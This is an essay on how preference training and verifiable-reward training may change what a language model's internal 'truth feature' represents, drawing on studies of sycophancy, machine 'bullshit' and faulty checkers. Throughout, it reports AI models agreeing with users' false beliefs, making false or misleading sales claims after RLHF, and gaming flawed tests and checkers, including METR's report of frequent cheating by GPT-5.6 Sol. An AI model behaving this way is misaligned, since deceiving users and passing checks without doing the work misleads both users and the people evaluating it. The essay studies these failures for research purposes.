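Suppose a user asks whether his poem scans, and it doesn't. The old model gives the true but unwelcome answer a probability of 0.7 and the false but welcome one 0.3. The true answer has a reward of 0, the false one has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The true answer keeps its weight of 0.7, since exp(0) is 1. The false one gets a weight of 0.3 × exp(1/0.5), or about 2.22. Dividing by the total of 2.92 gives the false answer a probability of 0.76 and the true one 0.24. With β = 2, the false answer's probability would rise only to 0.41, and with β = 0.1 it would be almost 1.

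For two answers, the formula is simpler in terms of odds:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + (reward gap)/β.

Truth isn't a term in the formula, so it can affect the result only through the old probabilities, which come from earlier training, or through the reward gap, if truth influenced the raters' choices. The same is true of DPO, which solves the formula for the reward, r(y) = β ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) plus a constant, and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss. In the example, 0.5 × [ln(0.76/0.3) − ln(0.24/0.7)] gives back the reward gap of 1.

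Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the old model's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. The probability of agreeing then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

For the poem, the rise is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.39/2.92 = 0.46, from 0.3 to 0.76. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the rise small when the old model was already confident of the truth. If the old model had given the false answer a probability of 0.01, the same reward would have raised it to 0.07.

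When training changes the model only slightly, it shifts the model toward the group of answers with the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that this group can still lose most comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. Measured in log-odds, agreement's average reward advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree less. With stronger training, the few answers with the highest rewards matter most, and the direction can reverse. These results describe a tendency, because actual training only approximates the optimum they assume.

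### What the raters' choices depend on

If raters look up every claim and judge only accuracy, their choices would change if the facts did. This holds even if they make some mistakes. The true answer has a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, when raters choose it 80% of the time, and 0.41 when they choose it 60% of the time. Random mistakes therefore shrink the advantage of true answers, but a misconception that most raters share reverses it. In Krestnikov's experiments on text prediction, consistent errors also did more harm than random ones.

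Raters who can't check a claim have to judge it by what they can see, such as how plausible or confident the answer sounds. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such raters might reward agreement with a user's false belief either because they find a supportive answer kinder, even though they don't share the belief, or because they hold the same belief themselves. Training rewards what the user would welcome in the first case and what the rater believes in the second. The second reason should matter more when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more agreeable models.

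During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers that no person has read, using only the text of the prompt and the answer. But developers usually build the reward model from a language model, which may have a truth feature of its own. The reward model could use that feature to give true answers higher scores on topics that the raters never judged. Or it could learn that approved answers tend to agree with the user, and reward agreement.

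To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. To see whether this affects behaviour, they had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tries to remove several biases from reward models, lists agreement with the user among those still "unsolved".

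Raters may be less to blame than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines human choices in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Whether people preferred a validating answer depended on what the user claimed and whether the claim was valid. They often preferred validation when agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had stated a fact correctly. The paper suggests that a reward model could still learn from such data to favour agreement itself. If users are right in 90 of 100 conversations and raters reward only accuracy, a reward model that always favours agreement predicts 90 of the 100 choices. One that tracks truth predicts all 100, but truth may be much harder to compute than agreement.

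### The approval argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that raters who judge by accuracy give a model's features the function of tracking facts. Someone could agree that a feature represents whatever explains why using it raised the score, but argue that in preference training this is the raters' approval. Approval explains every success, including those in which the raters were wrong, which truth can't explain.

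One problem is that approval is almost the same thing as success, so it explains little about why an answer succeeded. Saying that an answer succeeded because raters approved of it is a bit like saying that a frog's snap succeeded because the frog got fed. We still want to know what about the answer led them to approve. If they looked the claim up, they approved because it was true.

A defender can reply that raters tend to approve of certain answers before they rate anything, and that this tendency explains their ratings of both true and false answers. But raters may approve of one answer because they checked it, another because it was polite and a third because they share a misconception. If so, "approved by raters" covers all these cases only because it groups several different explanations together.

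The argument may also prove too much, because it applies equally to a child who learns the capitals of Europe from a teacher who marks her answers. The marks explain all her successes, even where the teacher was wrong, but we would normally say that she has learned something about capitals. If the teacher wrongly insists that Zurich is the capital of Switzerland, the child has a false belief about Switzerland rather than a true one about the teacher. This comparison helps only if the model, like the child, can already represent the subject before the marking begins. A feature that represented truth after pretraining could perhaps keep that content while raters correct some of its values, but a feature created by preference training would have no earlier content to keep.

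The reply to the approval argument therefore works best where facts explain what raters choose. Where raters can't find out the facts, their approval depends only on how the answer looks to them, and it is hard to see how rewarding that approval could give a feature the function of tracking truth.

### A test where the user cannot check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this kind in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for its truth. In their main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helps a customer choose between three products. The customer has asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, but the customer can see only the prices.

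The researchers used 1,200 scenarios in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature, 1,200 in which it showed that the product lacked the feature, and 1,200 in which it left this unspecified. They compared Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what each assistant claimed about the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

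| What the table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table gave no information and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

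They measured how closely the claims followed the table with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. When a third of the products had the feature, a claim that a product had it was right 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. Claims that the feature was absent became slightly more reliable, going from 75% to 79% right. The model made far fewer of these claims, but they still depended on the table, so the network had not lost the information.

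The Bullshit Index compares the assistant's claims with its own beliefs instead of with the table. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and y is 1 when it claims that the statement is true and 0 when it claims that it is false, then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

The index is 0 when claims always match beliefs, and also when they always contradict them, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth. After RLHF the index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the facts rather than confused about them.

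The index can also rise because a model makes too many positive claims. Suppose a model gives 50 statements a probability of 0.9 and another 50 a probability of 0.1, then claims that all of the first group and 40 of the second are true. The correlation is 0.33, so the index is 0.67, although the model never denies a statement to which it gave a high probability. This looks more like a bias toward positive claims than indifference to truth, and the sharp rise in positive claims suggests that this bias caused much of the change in the shop.

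A more serious limitation is how the researchers measured the model's beliefs. They obtained p by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the first token of its answer. That probability is also an output, so it already depends on a readout. RLHF may have changed how the model talks to customers while leaving its multiple-choice answers mostly unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that two kinds of output diverged, but not whether a truth feature inside the network still followed the table. A probe on the activations during the sales conversation could test this.

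RLHF also increased paltering, misleading someone with statements that are literally true, by 57.8% in the shop. An assistant that praises an investment fund's past returns and omits its risks is paltering. Paltering also did more damage after training, as its estimated effect in a regression on how well customers' purchases suited them went from −0.49 to −0.89. A truth feature for single sentences could have a high value on everything such an assistant writes, so a probe for false sentences could miss this effect of rewarding approval.

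### Sycophancy in models released stage by stage

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Early studies disagreed about its cause. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF made little difference, according to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several assistants then on the market. Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma's team also found raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, raised the related worry that a model can learn to mislead the people who evaluate it.

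Preference training became the usual explanation for sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't fix the problem, because a rater has to reduce everything they care about to a choice between two answers, and agreement with the user remains in those choices as a surface sign of quality.

Some developers now release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure the effect of each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks that measure how often a model gives up a right answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions and is too validating in personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning had already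 brought the scores to at least 92% of their level after preference training.

This doesn't completely rule out rater approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues note that a sizable part of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had already had preference training. A model can therefore learn what raters approve of by imitating those example answers, before any rater has compared its own answers. They also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data matched an internal direction for sycophancy more strongly on average than the rejected ones.

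Yao and colleagues explain some of the earlier disagreement by separating two behaviours. The first is moving towards an answer that someone else endorses. In tests of 13 open models on multiple-choice questions, every base model moved towards a wrong option when the prompt included someone's endorsement of it, and an endorsement from a professor had more effect than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The second is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base model did.

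Only the second behaviour suggests that a model is tracking approval. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that tracked truth should take it into account, but a bare objection is very weak evidence. When the user objected and named an alternative, most of the post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model responding to evidence would give up the doubtful answers first.

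Whether preference training increases this behaviour depends on the model. In OLMo 2, it grew with each stage. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning produced the most compliant version and DPO then reduced the effect; Yang and colleagues found the same with different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved copies. In most lineages, models already yielded to users before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average rate. Post-training also largely determined which questions a model yielded on, which the average doesn't show. For Tülu 3 8B, using the copy saved after preference training to predict this pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% when using a model trained differently from the same base.

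The most informative case for the approval argument is one where preference training clearly did increase sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its right answers under pressure before DPO and 32% afterwards. (Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, but on a test with repeated rebuttals where the model already gave way 60% of the time.)

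The DPO data rewarded accuracy in pairs where only one of the two answers endorsed the user's premise. The endorsing answer was preferred 87.3% of the time when the premise was true, but only 10.6% when it was false. Yet the trained model became more likely to abandon the truth. The obvious explanation, that the preferred answers agreed with users' mistakes, doesn't fit these pairs.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to pairs that nobody had judged. The developers had labelled answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and answers from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model writes better answers, but it also gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often. A model trained on these pairs gave up 35% of its right answers, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving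 in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Almost none of the pairs contained a user disputing an answer, and removing 60,000 suspicious examples didn't help.

So a rise in sycophancy doesn't show that training selected for agreement with users. In this case, agreement seems to be a side effect of training a model to resemble one teacher more than another. The case also makes the approval argument look less plausible, because if a feature's content is whatever explains every success, a feature strengthened by these pairs would mean something like "more typical of Qwen3-32B than of Qwen3-0.6B". The results also count against *Via Negativa*, whose argument concerns human raters, because much of this sycophancy came from data in which no human expressed a preference.

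### What would show that a feature means approval

The prompts that Shapira and colleagues used make it possible to test whether a truth feature tracks approval. The user is wrong in every prompt, but the reward favours agreement on some and correction on others. Researchers could record the feature's value on false answers that agree with the user, and compare the two groups of prompts. If the feature tracks approval, its value should be higher where the reward favours agreement, even though truth and agreement with the user are the same in both groups.

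| What the feature tracks | False, agreeing answers that the reward favours | False, agreeing answers that the reward penalises |
|---|---|---|
| truth | low | low |
| agreement with the user | high | high |
| approval | high | low |

The reward scores should come from the reward model used to train the language model being tested, because another reward model may favour different answers. Running the same test on a copy of the language model from before preference training would show whether the pattern was already there.

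Another test would separate what a user believes from what a user wants. Yao and colleagues added various sentences to their questions, including one in which the user is "really hoping" for a certain answer for personal reasons. The hope indicates which answer the user would welcome but provides almost no evidence about which is right. They also included a sentence that merely mentions an option, because a mention alone makes a model more likely to choose it. If a truth feature rose more for a hoped-for answer than for one the prompt only mentioned, it would be responding to what the user would welcome.

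But even with a perfect result in the table, the feature might represent truth and make the same mistakes as the reward model. A training experiment could help rule this out. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same shop conversations, where the table in the prompt settles the facts, rewarding one copy for accurate claims and the other for claims that please the customer. They would then examine the feature in both copies on a product that lacks what the customer wants.

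If the feature stayed low in both copies and only their sales talk differed, preference training would have changed the readout, with no sign that it had changed the content. If the feature became high in the second copy, the researchers could give that copy a task that requires the real facts, such as listing the parts the customer would have to buy separately. If the copy listed the missing part correctly while its supposed truth feature was still high for the claim that the product included it, the copy would have to be getting the fact from somewhere else in the network. Together with the reward history, that would be good evidence that the feature had come to represent approval.

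## Verifiable rewards: truth or what the checker accepts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program, whose results aren't affected by a confident tone or a user's wish to be right. This checker compares each answer with a standard, such as a key, a set of tests or a formal statement, usually chosen by a person or another model. How far the reward depends on the facts therefore varies from one checker to another.

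### Scoring attempts against each other

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the standard objective in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The checker returns r = 1 if it accepts the model's final answer and r = 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average r over all problems and attempts.

Most open reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

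advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The change is greater when the advantage is larger in size.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Dr. MAS* (2026) divides by the number of attempts when calculating the standard deviation, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

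If the checker also accepts one of the six wrong answers, that answer gets +1.29, the same as the two right answers, and the other five get −0.77. If the checker instead rejects one of the right answers because the model wrote "0.5" and the key has "1/2", that answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones, and the other right answer gets +2.65.

Truth affects the rewards only through the checker's verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an idealised analysis in which GRPO makes success more likely than it was before training. Gupta and Joshi note that the analysis holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so it also covers mistaken acceptances.

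Many checkers also check only the final answer. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, it passes, and training reinforces its false steps along with the rest. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems their models answered correctly. The trained model reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning on 2 of 25 school problems and 2 of 6 competition problems. Results were similar for the model before this training.

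### How each checker depends on the facts

| Checker | How the facts affect the reward | When a wrong answer passes | When a right answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| match with a human-written answer | through what the author of the key knew or worked out | the key is wrong | the answer has an unexpected form |
| unit tests | through what the program does on the chosen inputs | the tests leave out the inputs on which it goes wrong | the tests demand details that the task never mentioned |
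| formal proof checker | through what follows from the axioms | the formal statement differs from the problem | the model finds no proof, or the translation is unprovable |
| forecast settled by later events | through the event itself, as someone reports it | an unlikely event happens | a likely event doesn't happen |

An answer key is much like a rater's judgement written down in advance. If the key's author wrongly believes that Napoleon was unusually short, training rewards the model for saying so every time the question comes up. Keys are more reliable in mathematics, where the author can calculate the answer and others can check it, but they still contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that annotation errors affected 62% of one sample of questions about databases.

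The comparison can also go wrong. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The same audit found a checker that accepted whole numbers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests depend more directly on the facts because they run the program, so a faulty program can fail even if every reader thinks it works. But the tests cover only some inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval's coding problems 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

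A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a statement follows from its axioms, which is as close to a guarantee of truth as any checker gives. However, it does not certify that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, no even prime is greater than 2, so if a translator produces a claim about all such primes, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including vacuous statements like this one and unprovable ones.

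The reward for a forecast depends on what happens, so nobody needs to know the answer when the model gives it. Reports of the outcome can still be wrong, and developers who train on past events must keep the outcome out of the training texts. The reward is also noisy. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing, "yes" is the better answer, but it will turn out wrong 30% of the time.

Although a forecasting reward depends on truth, the model's most useful internal state would track how well the evidence supports each outcome. On Millikan's theory, that state could still mean "this will happen", because its use succeeds only when the event occurs. On Neander's theory, it would more likely mean "the evidence favours this", because the network can be sensitive only to the evidence.

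Some developers have no answer key, so they reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), this training improved a model at first and then rapidly made it worse, because the model's common errors became labels for further training. Removing the wrong labels stabilised its performance. This reward adds no new information about the world, but it can bring out information the model already has.

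### Passing the tests and fixing the bug

Even carefully built tests can reject right answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description and changes the code, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description left out.

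For example, one task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't include. A correct solution that uses another name therefore fails. These percentages apply only to the difficult problems in the audit. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests also accept wrong answers. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the most common issue human reviewers named was that the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix. The figure was 4.1% in a mostly automated review.

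A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added this parameter, so its success came partly from information about the project in its training texts.

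Both sets are tests of finished models, and the audits don't show that any developer used them as rewards. But training environments have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that repeatedly revised incorrect code until it passed. It succeeded on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and on at least 25% of those in R2E-Gym, which researchers use to train coding agents.

When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to distinguish passing a task from solving it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

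METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6's time horizon was about 11.3 hours under this rule, but more than 270 hours when attempts that involved cheating counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. They show how much a score can depend on whether passing the checker is enough to count as success, but not whether faulty rewards in training caused the cheating.

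### Which property training selects

Researchers can plant a fault in a checker to see what training follows when truth and acceptance disagree. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the test problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When the faulty checker also accepted answers that began with "Certainly", rather than those containing "python", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. When the fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, presumably because ordinary attempts received more reward. In another version, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

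Checker faults that nobody planted can have the same effect. Helff and colleagues asked models to find a general rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tested only whether each example was put in the right class. Trained models learned to list the examples one by one instead, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

In all these cases, training selected whatever the checker accepted. But an error rate alone doesn't show how far this will take a model from the truth. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors are otherwise random, then

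average reward for a right answer − average reward for a wrong answer = (1 − b) − a.

This difference, which Gupta and Joshi call J, is positive as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. With a = b = 0.4 it is 0.2, so the reward still favours right answers. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

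When a checker errs at random, truth remains the model's best available guide to what the checker will accept, but a fault tied to a keyword gives the model a better one. Like raters' mistakes, a checker's errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern, but here the model must also be able to produce that pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with incomplete tests, which raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The mistaken acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps.

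Like approval, acceptance accounts for every success but explains little about why an answer succeeded. With many checkers, though, we can learn why by reading the code. If the code compares a number with a correct key, an answer passes because its number is right, but if the code only looks for the word "python", an answer containing that word passes whether or not it is true.

We would normally confirm this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different, but that makes little sense in arithmetic, since 7 × 8 could not have been 57. Researchers can instead change the answer key to 57 and see which answer training strengthens. We already know from the formula for the advantage that it would be 57. Even so, truth played a part when the key was right, because whoever wrote it got 56 by working out the product.

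Truth and checker acceptance therefore coincide when the checker is right, because of the facts, about every answer the model tries or could easily have tried. Otherwise, the model may later come across a fault in the checker that did not show up earlier in training.

Even a serious fault in the checker need not make a truth feature represent what the checker accepts. A model that earns its reward by writing "python" can do so without using the feature, and training would then stop maintaining the feature without giving it a new function. The feature seems more likely to come to represent acceptance when the checker's mistakes are common but take many forms, because the model then has to predict whether each answer will pass. Researchers could test this with code changes that pass their tests without fixing the bug. A truth feature should have a low value on the statement "this change fixes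 the bug", while an acceptance feature should have a high one.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A model can become more accurate after this kind of training even if the reward doesn't favour any particular answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems.

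| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it gave the correct answer | 29.1 |
| it matched the most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| it matched a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| a random draw with a 50% chance came up | 21.4 |
| it put some answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often writes Python code while it reasons, though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. During training with the wrong and random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

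In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could cause this. GRPO usually limits, or clips, how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. An update gains nothing by raising a token's probability from 0.1 to above 0.12, but for a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limits on decreases apply to both tokens. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so clipping favours tokens that were already probable. This model was already likely to write code.

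Other researchers think the model had memorised the test. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 80% of each problem. It completed the text and gave the correct answer for 58% of the MATH-500 problems, but for none in AIME 2025, a competition held after its training. On AIME 2025, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how training with spurious rewards could switch a model from reasoning to recall.

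Both explanations are disputed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are and cannot replace informative rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a problem, and assigned rewards at random. A copy of OLMo 2 trained this way improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the models any mathematics. Part of the gain may come from learning to finish answers in the requested format.

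Biologists distinguish selection from drift, in which a trait spreads by chance rather than because of what it does. Training with random rewards resembles drift. If it strengthens a truth feature, the cause can't be the feature's effect on the reward, because the average reward is the same whatever the feature does. The feature therefore gains no new selected function. Training with the wrong-answer reward selected for matching an incorrect answer, yet the model became more accurate, so the direction of a change in accuracy doesn't show what training selected for.

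Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. An experimenter who wants to attribute a change in a truth feature to correct rewards therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained the same way but with random rewards.

### New abilities or existing ones

The results with random rewards suggest that some of this training draws out what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues argue that this is true of current training in general. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes.

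Yue and colleagues found that models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@100 falls to 50%. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base model also assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions.

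Tu and colleagues review evidence for and against the view that training can go beyond the base model. ProRL, a method with much longer training and periodic resets, reportedly found solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, especially on problems where the base model was weak. Trained models' advantage also tends to look larger when a solution must have valid reasoning as well as a right answer. But several published gains shrank when Tu and colleagues tested models under matched conditions. The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends the view that training can go beyond the base model.

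What a feature has the function of indicating doesn't depend much on whether training on verifiable rewards adds new abilities. Even if it adds none, it can give a function to a feature that pretraining built. Similarly, feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, but flight still became one of their functions.

But the dispute does matter for how much a model can learn from a checker. If a model gives the true answer on 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain it. In the other groups every attempt fails, and the checker's access to the facts makes no difference. When the true answer appears, each pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information. A checker is therefore a slow way to supply facts that the texts never contained.

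### From mathematics and code to history and medicine

Most training with verifiable rewards uses mathematics and code, but a truth feature can also activate on sentences about Napoleon or appendicitis. Suppose training on mathematics has given the feature the function of indicating truth in mathematics. In every case that affected the reward, an answer was true if and only if it was mathematically correct, so the reward history alone doesn't determine whether the feature represents truth or mathematical correctness.

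In animals, selected functions extend to new cases. If a frog meets a species of fly that none of its ancestors met, its detector still has the function of helping it find food, because the same mechanism is at work. Similarly, a truth feature could keep its function when the subject changes to history, provided that the same feature feeds the same readout. It might still be much less accurate there, as the frog's detector would be in a place full of drifting black seeds.

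This makes the question partly empirical. Since Ying and colleagues found domain-specific truth directions as well as a shared one, we can't assume that mathematics and history use the same feature. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on mathematics alone, one with correct rewards and one with random rewards, then remove the shared direction from each copy's activations. If this harmed answers about both mathematics and history more in the copy trained with correct rewards, those rewards would have made the model rely more on the shared direction in history as well as in mathematics.

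Historical misconceptions would be a further test. If the feature became more accurate about Napoleon after training with correct rewards on mathematics, but not after training with random ones, that would suggest its function is to indicate truth in general. If it became more accurate on equations but still matched what the texts say about Napoleon, its function might be to indicate truth only in mathematics.

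Evidence from whole models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning on some subjects improves performance on others. Tu and colleagues report that performance in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, improves even when the reinforcement learning is on other subjects, while performance on logic puzzles and tables improves mainly when the training includes them. Faulty rewards can also lower performance on other subjects. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small Llama model's score on a school science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when it was trained with uncorrected checker errors.

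Willingness to answer seems to transfer more easily than accuracy. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a version trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning. The original left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and the reasoning version left 63, but their accuracy on the questions both answered was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). Right-or-wrong rewards could have caused the drop in unanswered questions, because under them a guess is worth at least as much as a blank. However, a version trained only on example solutions left just 76 questions unanswered, so the reward isn't needed to explain the drop.

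Developers can also reward medical answers directly instead of relying on transfer, but checkers in medicine are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a weak language model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of its newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%.

Requiring an exact match with an answer key avoids that problem but can reward something other than truth. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 25,000 cases from a diagnostic dataset. Each case had a list of conditions that were plausible given the patient's symptoms and history, and a diagnosis passed if it matched a name on the list, whether or not the patient had that condition. A feature strengthened by this reward would have been useful because it tracked which diagnoses the evidence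 supported, and that is closer to tracking warrant than truth.

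## When later training changes what an existing feature means

After a truth feature forms in pretraining, the model usually goes through two more kinds of training, one that rewards answers human raters approve of and one that rewards answers an automated checker accepts. This later training could leave the feature's content unchanged, replace it, or make it vary by topic. Philosophers of biology have discussed a similar problem, since many animal parts began with one function and now have another.

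### Firing, use, maintenance and content

Later training can change four things about a feature:

- its firing, meaning which statements give it a high value
- its use, meaning which later computations read it and what they do with it
- its maintenance, meaning the reason it stays in the network
- its content, meaning what it represents, and so which statements it is mistaken about

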